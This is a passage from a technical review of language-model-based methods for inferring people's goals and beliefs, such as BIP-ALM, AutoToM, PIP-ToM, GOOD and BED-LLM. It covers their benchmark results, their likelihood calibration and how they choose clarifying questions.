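The ratios Jin and colleagues do report are smaller. In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and a cupcake, then closes it without taking anything. Together, the two actions favour the goal of finding a salmon over that of finding a plate by only 1.32 to 1, a posterior of 57% for the salmon. The ratio is small because closing the oven counts against the plate, but opening it counted in favour, since there was a plate inside. Yet Karen could not see into the closed oven. The prompt lists the true state of the home next to her belief, and both seem to have affected the language model's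 probabilities.

### The MMToM-QA test

Jin and colleagues tested BIP-ALM on their MMToM-QA benchmark, which has 600 two-choice questions about 134 videos. Half of the questions are about goals and half are about beliefs. They also gave a sample of 120 questions to 180 people. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, answered the questions directly.

| | Goal questions correct | All questions correct |
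|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4V | 34.7% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 73.8% |

When the person opened a container and closed it again without taking anything, GPT-4V answered only 4% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get half of them right, so its mistakes were systematic. Jin and colleagues suspect that it answered as if the person must want something inside the container. BIP-ALM answered 72% of the same questions correctly.

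The GPT-5.4 result comes from *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but its scores show that two years of progress improved performance on belief questions and not on goal questions. It answered 98% of the belief questions correctly, about as many as people did, but still did no better than chance on goals.

Accuracy on two-choice questions measures only whether the likelihood ratio favors the correct answer. BIP-ALM's ratio of 1.32 to 1 for Karen counts as a success, and so would 1,000 to 1. A system that combines the ratio with a prior, or watches Karen for another hour, would reach very different conclusions from the two ratios.

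### What the language model learned from a planner

Before the test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BIP-ALM's language model on 20,000 examples from 1,000 other simulated videos. Each example gave the state, the person's goal and belief, and the action that followed. A planner, a program that works out how to reach a given goal, chose all of these actions. Fine-tuning reduces the average of −log P(action | state, goal, belief), which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the planner takes each action. A fine-tuned likelihood therefore reflects the rationality of the planner that generated its training data.

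In Emily's case, the simulated people notice every object in a room except those in closed containers. A model trained on them learns that someone who walks past a wine glass doesn't want one. Real people overlook things on crowded tables, so walking past a glass is much weaker evidence that they don't want it.

The study's comparison with untuned models shows how much BIP-ALM's success depended on the planner's data. GPT-J is a second open model, with 6 billion parameters.

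| Language model inside BIP-ALM | Goal questions, before and after fine-tuning | Belief questions, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 51.0%, 69.0% | 79.7%, 81.7% |
| LLaMA 2 | 53.3%, 73.3% | 66.0%, 80.3% |

BIP-ALM beat GPT-4 overall even without fine-tuning, as Jin and colleagues stress, but on goal questions the untuned versions scored at chance and beat GPT-4 only because it scored below chance. What LLaMA 2 and GPT-J had learned about people from ordinary text did not help BIP-ALM tell one goal from another. A more capable model may not have fixed this. When Liao and colleagues ran BIP-ALM with GPT-4o, presumably without the planner's data, it got 48.0% of the goal questions right.

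Conventional inverse planning has to run a planner for every hypothesis. BIP-ALM is "accelerated" because it replaces those runs with a network trained to imitate a planner, so inference takes less computation. The assumption of rationality remains, but it is harder to inspect than in methods that keep an explicit Boltzmann planner.

The planner also influenced the answer key. To write a question, a program simulated what the planner would do under each possible goal and belief, then used the results to rule out hypotheses. One of the two answer options came from the remaining hypotheses and the other from those ruled out. On every question tested, most participants agreed with the key, so it is not arbitrary. But that agreement is evidence only about the observers, as with the moving dot of Baker and colleagues.

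Jin and colleagues also ran a smaller test on real people's actions. Three participants who had never seen the system steered an avatar through two new apartments, which yielded 40 videos and 120 questions. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 77.0%, almost the same as before, and GPT-4V scored 48.9%. On the goal questions, BIP-ALM scored 68.3% with LLaMA 2 and 75.0% with GPT-J, but with only 60 of these questions, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points.

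This is good evidence that the method doesn't break down when a human chooses the actions, but weaker evidence that the likelihood fits people in general. The researchers assigned the participants' goals, the search task left little room for habit or a change of mind, and the questions came from the same procedure as before. Agents with deliberately planted errors provide a much stricter test of the assumption of rationality.

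### Several people at once

BIP-ALM's hypotheses can't represent a second person. Liao and colleagues describe a scene in which Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. If Jessica believed the magazine was in the cabinet, she was trying to help and made a mistake, but if she believed it was on the table, she was probably misleading him. Her advice is evidence about her intention only when combined with both what she believed about the magazine's location and what she thought Kevin wanted.

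In LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning), a hypothesis can also include what one person believes about the home, whether they mean to help or hinder someone else, and what they think the other person is after. The language model scores actions and remarks against the hypothesis. LIMP describes all of this in ordinary language instead of BIP-ALM's symbols. Its accompanying benchmark, MuMA-ToM, has 900 questions about 225 episodes of people interacting in simulated homes. LIMP answered 76.6% of them correctly, compared with 63.6% for GPT-4o alone and 93.5% for humans. It scored 93.4% on questions about people's beliefs about where things are, but only about 68% on whether someone meant to help and about the same on what one person thought another wanted.

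Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoToM* that LIMP handles only two levels of reasoning, such as what Jessica thinks about Kevin's goal, and that both LIMP and BIP-ALM assume every goal is to find an object. Neither method transfers well to the other's benchmark. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, where both used GPT-4o, BIP-ALM scored 35.3% on MuMA-ToM and LIMP scored 55.3% on MMToM-QA.

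### Letting the system choose its own variables

With AutoToM, researchers don't have to decide in advance what a hypothesis contains. A language model first extracts the states, actions and remarks from a story and puts them in order. It then proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question, choosing from what the person observed, believes and wants. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the system discards those that score badly. The language model estimates each local probability, such as the probability of an action given a goal and a belief, and the system combines these estimates into a posterior using ordinary arithmetic.

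If the result is too uncertain, the system revises the model. It rates each version by a utility:

utility = −(entropy of the posterior) − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 0 when one is certain and 0.693 when both are equally likely. The system adds whichever variable raises the utility most. If the utility is still below −0.693, the system also includes the previous step of the story and tries again.

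In one of the test stories, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model includes only her observation and belief, and it gives a posterior of 0.50 and a utility of −0.733. Adding her goal and action helps because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses. The posterior for "fresh" rises to 0.97 and the utility to −0.195, so the search stops.

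AutoToM's rule favors confident answers, whether or not the evidence justifies the confidence. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, the utility reaches the threshold once one answer has a probability of about 67%. For someone who always opens the left cupboard out of habit, the correct posterior is 50–50. AutoToM would treat that result as a fault in its model and keep adding variables and earlier steps until one answer became probable enough.

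AutoToM also computes local probabilities differently from BIP-ALM. It prompts a language model to say whether an action is "likely" or "unlikely" given a goal and a belief, and uses the probability of the answer. The result is a rating of how well the action fits the goal and belief, not a likelihood. The prompt includes the instruction "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely", which pushes the scores of common and rare actions closer together.

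The prompts also contain many hand-written assumptions about psychology. They state that an action inconsistent with a person's belief is very unlikely unless the person wants to hinder someone. They also state that people say what they believe when they want to help, and something else when they want to hinder. Researchers used to put this kind of assumption about rational behaviour into a formula. Assumptions written in English are easy to edit, but nobody can tell from the wording how strongly they affect the likelihoods.

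That effect can be very large, as BIP-ALM's and AutoToM's answers to two similar questions show. In one, Elizabeth is looking for a water glass and is about to open the microwave. BIP-ALM's ratio in favour of her thinking that the glass may be inside is 1.82 to 1. In the other, Mark is looking for a salmon and is also about to open the microwave. From that action alone, AutoToM gives a probability of 0.998, or about 500 to 1, that he thinks the salmon is inside. Both answers are correct according to the benchmark, but they are hardly compatible as measurements of how strongly an action supports a belief. Few people would be 99.8% sure about Mark, who had already looked in the stove and four cabinets and may simply have been checking each place in the kitchen in turn, although Zhang and colleagues say that AutoToM can produce confidence estimates like those of humans.

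### AutoToM's results and cost

In the first version of the study, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. When Zhang and colleagues chose the variables by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automatic selection lowered it by only 1.8 points. Automatic selection generalizes better than a fixed structure. A structure suited to a single person with incomplete information scored 79.8% on MMToM-QA, above AutoToM's 75.5%, but 50.8% on MuMA-ToM, where AutoToM reached 81.4%. Liao and colleagues report a higher score for AutoToM on MMToM-QA, 83.0% overall and 69.3% on the goal questions.

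AutoToM used about 31 calls to the language model and 14,400 tokens per MMToM-QA question. Considering every step of the story would have raised this to 117 calls and 57,200 tokens and improved accuracy by only one percentage point. Considering only the last action took 13 calls and scored 74.3%. Most MMToM-QA questions therefore seem answerable from a single action, which makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a system accumulates evidence correctly over a long sequence.

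The accuracy of the inference depends on the quality of the language model's probabilities. In Liao and colleagues' tests on MuMA-ToM, AutoToM scored 37.8% with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, while the same model answering directly scored 48.3%. AutoToM also seems less necessary with stronger models. GPT-5.4 alone scored 85.5% on MuMA-ToM, more than AutoToM with GPT-4o, although nobody has reported AutoToM's score with GPT-5.4. The exception is inferring goals on MMToM-QA, where GPT-5.4 alone scored 20 points lower than AutoToM with GPT-4o.

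### Evidence that the person never had

Liao and colleagues argue that earlier systems have no rule for which events count as evidence for which claims. A full record of an episode contains events that the person never saw, and these can influence the estimate of what the person believes or wants, as the plate in the closed oven seems to have done with Karen. Their system, PIP-ToM, counts an event as evidence for a claim only if the relevant person had access to it, its source is suitable, and it bears on the claim. Jessica's advice, for instance, can be evidence of what she told Kevin but not of where the magazine is.

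PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. It then runs an AutoToM-style inference and adjusts the local scores:

adjusted score = original score × factor, up to a maximum of 1

The factor is above 1 if the admitted evidence supports the hypothesis, below 1 if the evidence contradicts it, and exactly 1 if the evidence is missing or unclear. For example, if the hypothesis is that an object is in a cabinet, the factor is below 1 after the cabinet is found empty, but exactly 1 if nobody has looked inside.

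Liao and colleagues tested the records of access with 50 short stories in which someone sees an object in one place before it moves to one of two others. Each story had four versions, depending on where the object went and whether the person saw it move. When the move was hidden, PIP-ToM identified the person's belief correctly 99% of the time. Without the separate records, accuracy fell to 22%, and all 78 errors gave the object's true location as the person's belief. PIP-ToM got all four versions right for 96% of the stories, compared with 18% for AutoToM. This is convincing evidence of a leak in the earlier approach, although the test covers beliefs and not goals.

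The benchmark results, all with GPT-4o, show which parts of the system matter for goals:

| | MMToM-QA, goal questions | MMToM-QA, all | MuMA-ToM, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32.3% | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| AutoToM | 69.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| PIP-ToM | 90.3% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| PIP-ToM without separate records | 76.0% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| PIP-ToM without the factors | 70.5% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
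| Humans | 88.5% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

PIP-ToM scored slightly above the human average on MMToM-QA and used about 7,000 tokens per question, compared with 8,000 for AutoToM. On MuMA-ToM, it used 19,000 tokens per question, compared with 13,600 for AutoToM.

Without the factors, PIP-ToM scores about the same as AutoToM on goals, so nearly all of its improvement there depends on rules that the researchers wrote about how observations, actions and remarks bear on different kinds of claim. These rules partly depend on the task, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of mental state may require new ones. The researchers also assume an accurate record of events and have not tested what happens when the vision system makes mistakes. The high scores show that a language model's likelihood can be corrected by hand to fit these benchmarks, but because both household benchmarks consist of simulated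 episodes, they don't show that the corrected likelihood describes people better.

The corrected scores are also not necessarily probabilities. Liao and colleagues describe the factors as heuristic adjustments and caution that the final numbers may not be calibrated. Poor calibration matters little when the task is only to pick the better of two answers. It matters more when an assistant must decide whether to fetch the wine glass or ask Emily what she is looking for, because that decision depends on how likely its guess is to be right.

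## Scoring what people say and choosing what to ask them

An assistant that talks to people can score their remarks directly and ask a question when it is unsure what they want. Choosing a question requires more from the likelihood model than interpreting a reply, because the assistant needs to know how likely every possible answer is under each goal.

### Role-playing each candidate goal

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), a method for shopping assistants and household robots. GOOD keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and repeats five steps:

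1. A language model writes a question based on the task and the conversation so far, and the person answers it.
2. For each goal on the list, a language model receives the transcript and an instruction to role-play as a person who wants that goal. GOOD adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the person's answer.
3. If none of the goals explains the answer well enough, a language model proposes new ones.
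4. A language model names goals that no longer fit the conversation or would be unsafe, and GOOD deletes them. It also deletes any goal that has come last for several rounds.
5. GOOD scores the remaining goals again and gives the top few to a planner, which might add items to a shopping basket.

Step 2 supplies the likelihood. "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable when the model plays someone who wants cocoa than when it plays someone who wants noodles. GOOD also divides each score by the sum over all the goals, which doesn't change the goals' ranking. The method needs the log-probabilities of words the model did not generate, so Ma and colleagues used an open model, the 8-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama 3.

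GOOD's published pseudocode departs from Bayes' rule by ranking the goals on the score of the latest answer, without carrying forward the probabilities from the previous round. The prompt includes the earlier conversation, but the score measures only how probable the latest answer is under each goal. Suppose Ana says she'd like something sweet, which favours cocoa over noodles by 10 to 1. The assistant then asks how many servings she needs, and she says "two", which is equally probable under both goals. Bayes' rule keeps the odds at 10 to 1, whereas a ranking based on "two" alone returns them to even. As written, GOOD retains earlier evidence mainly through the goals it has added or deleted.

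### The unspecified goal

Bayes' rule can compare only the goals on the list. If Ana wants lemonade and the list contains only cocoa and noodles, one of the two will still be rated more probable, perhaps by a wide margin. To guard against this, GOOD adds an entry called the "unspecified goal", for which it prompts the model to role-play a person without saying what the person wants. If Ana's words are more probable under this prompt than under any of the real goals, GOOD takes no action and asks a language model for new goals. The list starts with only this entry, so GOOD always looks for new goals after the first answer.

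Suppose Ana says, "I'd like something refreshing", and the log-probability of her words is −14 if her goal is cocoa, −17 if it is noodles and −12 if no goal is specified. If only cocoa and noodles are compared, cocoa has a probability of 95%. When the unspecified goal is included, it gets 88% and cocoa falls to 12%, so GOOD searches for a goal that better explains her words.

The idea is sound because a model given no particular goal should roughly average over the goals people commonly have. A goal that explains Ana's words should make them more probable than that average does. But a goal can pass this test without being right. "Wants a drink" would probably pass, and GOOD might then never propose lemonade. An answer such as "Yes, please" is about equally probable with or without a goal, so small differences in wording can decide whether GOOD starts a search.

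### GOOD's results

Ma and colleagues first tested the scoring step separately. They took multiple-choice questions with five possible answers and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each answer four times. They used the 20 paraphrases as the goals and the original wording of the correct answer as the person's remark. The inference was correct if the highest-scoring goal was a paraphrase of that answer.

| Model | Real goals only | With the unspecified goal added |
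|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 88.3% | 86.4% |

These figures are well above the roughly 20% that guessing would score, but the task is easy. A paraphrase shares words and meaning with the original, whereas "something refreshing" shares no words with "lemonade". The test also always included the right goal, so it shows that the unspecified goal rarely displaces a good hypothesis. It provides no evidence that the unspecified goal detects when the right goal is missing.

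Ma and colleagues do not explain why the larger model did worse. It may have been able to answer the question in the prompt correctly more often. It would then give the correct answer's words a high probability whichever goal it was role-playing, so the probabilities would differ less between goals.

They then tested the whole system on ten shopping profiles, such as someone who wants a chocolate cake but is allergic to gluten, and five household profiles. GPT-4o-mini played the users. They compared GOOD with two reduced versions. One kept the list of goals but asked a language model to name the most likely one instead of computing likelihoods. The other kept no goals and chose its actions directly from the dialogue. Raters compared the final basket, or the robot's completed actions, with the user's profile.

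GOOD clearly beat the version without inference in both domains, according to both human raters and a language model acting as judge. It did not clearly beat the version that used the dialogue directly. The language-model judge preferred GOOD in the shopping tasks, but the human ratings showed no significant difference, and neither set of ratings showed one in the household tasks. The study had only 13 human evaluations for the shopping tasks and 19 for the household tasks, so it could have missed a modest advantage. The evidence supports computing likelihoods if a system already keeps a list of goals, but leaves open whether it should keep one.

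In a later version of GOOD, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, dropped the role-play. A language model now reads the dialogue and judges which of two sets of goals is more likely, and the system keeps a tally of wins and losses:

score = wins ÷ (wins + losses)

The system acts on sets of goals with a high score and a low estimated variance. The score is closer to a posterior than to a likelihood because it includes the model's prior. The variance is a poor measure of uncertainty about the person's goals, because it shrinks as the model makes more comparisons, even if the person has said nothing new.

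On 30 questions of the paraphrase type, the tally picked the right goal every time. Asking a model directly for the likeliest goal, or for a probability distribution over the goals, scored between 56% and 63%. When a language model had to come up with the candidate goals itself, the tally's accuracy fell to 33%, and every other method scored between 27% and 37%. The tally's large advantage disappeared once the right goal might be missing from the list, which makes finding the right goal harder than ranking the candidates.

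### Advice as evidence

The same kind of score can reveal what a speaker believes. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied people and a computer model learning simple video games. Players see a grid of coloured squares and have to discover the rules, sometimes with a message of advice from an earlier player. The computer model keeps 20 candidate theories of the rules, each written as a program that it can run as a game, and weighs them as follows:

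P(theory | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | theory) × P(advice | theory) × P(theory)

The system estimates P(advice | theory) by describing a theory to the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B, prompting it for advice to a future player, and taking the probability that the model assigns to the message the earlier player wrote. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable if the theory includes a rule that yellow squares kill the player.

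In an experiment with 120 people, advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25. For the computer model, the median fell from 2.5 to 1.25. The model uses advice both through the likelihood and by having the language model suggest rules to consider. Removing these suggestions lowered the model's learning efficiency by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was still 0.030 higher than with experience alone. The likelihood therefore accounted for about a third of the benefit of advice.

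Colas and colleagues concede that the language model is not an accurate model of human speakers, but argue that only relative likelihoods across theories matter. The sizes of those ratios still matter, because the learner weighs advice against experience. If a message favours a wrong theory by 1,000 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, the learner needs much more contrary experience to abandon it.

Some evidence suggests that the computer model fits human speakers poorly. It learned more from machine-written messages than from human ones, even when the machine-written messages drew on human players' games. Human messages contained analogies such as "orange is like terminator", along with general strategies and feelings. Other people could use these, but the model mostly could not. Tests where a language model plays the user would not reveal this kind of mismatch.

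The formula also does not account for mistaken speakers, because it assumes that the theory the speaker believes is true. About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a message warned against green squares that were harmless, and the model avoided them for its first three episodes. A person who received a wrong warning about them did the same.

### What a question is worth

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal that a system predicts a question will bring. The easiest way to calculate it uses the possible answers:

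EIG(question) = H(answer) − sum over goals of P(goal) × H(answer | goal)

H is entropy, measured here in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's goal. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the system knew what the person wanted.

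Suppose Ana is equally likely to want tea or black coffee, and the assistant considers asking whether she needs milk. It predicts that she would say yes with probability 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.1 if she wants black coffee. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.5, so her answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given either goal, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The question is therefore expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about her goal.

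If the behaviour model overstates the two rates as 0.99 and 0.01, the second term falls to 0.08 and the question appears to be worth 0.92 bits. After a "yes", the assistant would be 99% sure of tea when it should be 90% sure. Its odds of 99 to 1 would exceed even the 81 to 1 justified by two independent answers at 9 to 1 each. An assistant that stops asking at 95% confidence would stop after this one answer, which is too early.

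Overstatement can also make a model choose the wrong question. Suppose a second question has true rates of 0.8 and 0.2, which makes it worth 0.28 bits, about half as much as the question about milk. A model that exaggerates only the second question's rates, to 0.99 and 0.01, will choose it anyway. If the model exaggerates every question to a similar degree, it may still rank them correctly, but it will be too confident after each answer.

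*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the game of twenty questions to show why the second term matters. The player already knows that the answer is a man born in the twentieth century. The numbers are illustrative.

| Candidate question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the man is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
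| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Many earlier systems assumed that the hypothesis determines the answer, which sets the second term to zero. Such a system would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. But nobody can say which kind of metal Elvis Presley would have preferred, so the answer would do little to narrow down the hypotheses.

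### From prompted questions to calculated ones

Before researchers calculated the value of questions in this way, they let the language model choose what to ask. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced GATE (generative active task elicitation). They prompted GPT-4 to ask people informative questions, then gave it each transcript and asked for the probability that the person would say yes to a new case. GATE doesn't use a list of goals or a separate likelihood, and it doesn't calculate the value of a question.

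The study recruited 388 people and gave each of them five minutes to convey their views on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. GATE led to better predictions than participants' own written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat written instructions on every topic, although the study was too small to establish the difference on the topic of stealing bread.

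Participants generally found GATE no more demanding than writing instructions. The instructions they wrote were sometimes wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Li, Tamkin and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, which worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions.

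Later systems added explicit probabilities. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) did this for online shopping, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) did it for news articles with a system called OPEN. Only BED-LLM takes a graded likelihood from the language model.

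| | Piriyakulkij and colleagues | OPEN | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the language model supplies | Questions, and a verdict on whether each answer fits each product | Relevant features, their order of importance, and the wording of questions | Hypotheses, questions, and the probability of each answer |
| Likelihood | 0 or 1 | Two-option Boltzmann formula | Token probabilities |
| Who answered | GPT-4 | 39 to 48 people per version | Language models |
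| Main result | Three questions achieved more than four from ordinary prompting | Predicted people's choices better than methods that relied on GPT-4 alone | Success at twenty questions rose by 37.4 percentage points on average |

Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran 150 tasks, each with a customer who wanted one of ten products of the same type, such as phone cases. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions at a time, and the system asked the one that should leave the least uncertainty about which product the customer wanted. The method had an advantage from the second question onwards. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight products, so no method could always find the right one of ten with three questions, which limited the scope for improvement.

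This system is fragile because every likelihood is 0 or 1, so a single answer that GPT-4 labels inconsistent with the right product permanently rules that product out. GPT-4 also simulated the customer, with the target product in its prompt, so the simulated answers were likely to agree with its own labels. Real customers misread questions and use words differently from product descriptions.

### OPEN: a written formula with real people

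In OPEN, the language model never estimates how people behave. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A person's preferences are a set of weights on these features, and the value of an article is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The likelihood is then

P(choose A over B | weights) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(value of B − value of A))

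This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β fixed at 1. The system represents its uncertainty with many possible sets of weights, calculates which comparison would give the most information about the weights, and has GPT-4 turn that comparison into a readable question with two example articles. Each option in a comparison has two of the ten features, so there are 990 possible comparisons, few enough to check them all.

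Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. Handa and colleagues tested the questions and the predictions separately. Given the same questions and answers, the formula predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. When the formula made all the predictions, OPEN's questions led to better results than comparisons chosen by GPT-4. GPT-4's wording also helped, since people who had to interpret the bare lists of features expressed their preferences much less accurately.

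The measure of success may favour OPEN's formula, because it counts each method's improvement over its own starting point. OPEN's weights start out centred on zero, so its first predictions are close to guesses, leaving plenty of room to improve. GPT-4's first predictions may already reflect which articles are popular, leaving less room. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than any comparisons, but OPEN's formula cannot use open-ended answers.

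### BED-LLM: probabilities from the model

BED-LLM prompts a language model to generate hypotheses, then multiple-choice questions that might distinguish between them. It uses the model's logits to get the probability of each possible answer under each hypothesis, and computes each question's expected information gain from these probabilities. After the user replies, it discards any hypothesis that assigns any reply so far a probability below a threshold, and adds new hypotheses.

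Choudhury and colleagues tested six questioning models on 100 targets in each of three categories, and removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the success rates with GPT-4o asking the questions:

| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o chooses among BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Leaves out the second term of the EIG formula | 88% | 64% | 49% |
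| Estimates hypotheses given answers, instead of answers given hypotheses | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| Doesn't discard contradicted hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

In the fourth version, the language model estimates the posterior directly, and the success rate was 23 to 38 points lower than the full method's. Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty is more trustworthy over a few possible answers than over an enormous range of hypotheses. The result supports using a language model to estimate P(answer | goal) and calculating the rest, at least in a game where most questions have factual answers.

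BED-LLM follows Bayes' rule only partly, however. It gives equal weight to every hypothesis that survives the threshold, because the language model's distribution over hypotheses is heavily overconfident. If the user's reply had a probability of 0.9 under one surviving hypothesis and 0.3 under another, Bayes' rule would favour the first by 3 to 1, but BED-LLM gives them equal weight. The graded probabilities help to choose the question but have little influence on how the system interprets the answer. This makes the method less sensitive to exaggerated likelihoods, but it also ignores weak evidence.

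A test on film preferences was closer to ordinary goal inference. Language models played 200 users, each with a paragraph describing their taste, and answered five multiple-choice questions. The system then recommended ten films, which the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from ordinary prompting, but the benefit was less striking than in twenty questions, and it disappeared when the second term of the formula was left out. That term matters more in preference questions because someone's taste in films only loosely determines their answers. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the user were different kinds of model, which is mildly encouraging for its use with people.

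### Asking only when the answer matters

Expected information gain counts all information about a goal equally, even if it would not change what the assistant does. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead compare the expected results of asking first with those of acting immediately. Their system, REVOIR, simulates the user's possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

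In the drinks example, suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.5. With answer rates of 0.9 and 0.1, asking about milk first raises this to 0.9, an improvement of 0.4. If interrupting the user reduces the value by 0.45, the assistant should make a drink without asking. But if its behaviour model overstates the rates as 0.99 and 0.01, the assistant calculates an improvement of 0.49 and asks. Errors in the likelihood can therefore affect whether the assistant asks, as well as which question it chooses.

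On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly one-fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than a version that always asked. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR often acted first.

REVOIR bases its beliefs about the user on a language model's written judgments of how consistent each possible intention is with the conversation. It does not use log-probabilities for this because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider them too sensitive to irrelevant features such as typos and text length. The objection is stronger for priors than for likelihoods. A long description of a goal is less probable than a short one, which would distort a prior based on its log-probability. But a typo in the user's message makes the message less probable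 under every goal, so much of its effect cancels when the goals are compared.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to several kinds of question and to free text, and tests this on financial investments. A language model rates how strongly a remark such as "I love volatility" bears on each dimension of preference, and the system uses the ratings to update its beliefs by a limited amount. GUIDE recommended better portfolios than OPEN after the first few questions, but mixing question types made its later recommendations less stable.

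Tiwari and colleagues also found that choosing the question with the highest expected information gain favoured types of question that were predicted to reduce uncertainty a lot but rarely did. GUIDE therefore adjusts its scores according to how much recent questions have actually reduced uncertainty. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing the user's true goal, but it can miss overrated questions if the same model predicts and interprets the answers, because an exaggerated likelihood will then make uncertainty appear to fall as predicted.

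REVOIR and GUIDE were developed with simulated users. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studied real people who received an assistant's advice, with or without clarifying questions, in scenarios such as one about a smart lock. Researchers wrote the questions and chose those they rated most useful, so the experiment tested how people respond to questions, not whether a formula can choose them.

Data from real people can also replace the language model's likelihood. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much their answers should reveal about a person's responses to other questions of interest. It estimates the probability of each answer with regressions fitted to earlier respondents' answers. This method needs past answers to every question, whereas a language model can estimate the answers to a question that nobody has asked before.

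## Keeping a written choice rule and letting the language model fill in the rest

A language model can help infer a person's goals without supplying the likelihood of their actions. The Boltzmann formula needs a list of possible goals, a description of the available actions and their costs, and a record of what the person did. Researchers used to prepare these inputs by hand for each new setting. Several systems now use a language model to prepare them, while the choice rule remains a written formula that anyone can read and change.

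### From a story to a planning problem

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, infer goals from short written stories about a game show in which Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, and some trophies are behind locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates the sentences into code, so "the bronze trophy is behind a red door" becomes a condition on the map, and "each door opens only with a key of its own colour" becomes a rule about unlocking. NIPE then generates a map that meets the conditions. A conventional planner finds the lowest-cost route to each trophy, and the Boltzmann formula turns the costs into probabilities for Alice's actions. The language model estimates no probabilities. Anyone checking the answer can read the translated rules, the map, the cost of each route and the value of β.

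In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. She walks four steps south. NIPE's prior makes each trophy's probability inversely proportional to its distance, so silver starts ahead of bronze by 5 to 3. Her first three steps are equally probable under either of these two goals. The fourth takes her past the silver trophy, which would be a serious mistake if she wanted it, so NIPE infers that she wants bronze. People made the same inference, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured silver when asked directly.

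Across 18 stories, NIPE's posteriors correlated at 0.93 with the average ratings of 46 participants, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was therefore good enough to translate the stories but very poor at inferring goals from them. GPT-4 did worst when a key opened only doors of a different colour, where its correlation with people's ratings was close to zero. Both GPT models answered without chain-of-thought, which may have disadvantaged them.

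### Scoring actions and instructions separately

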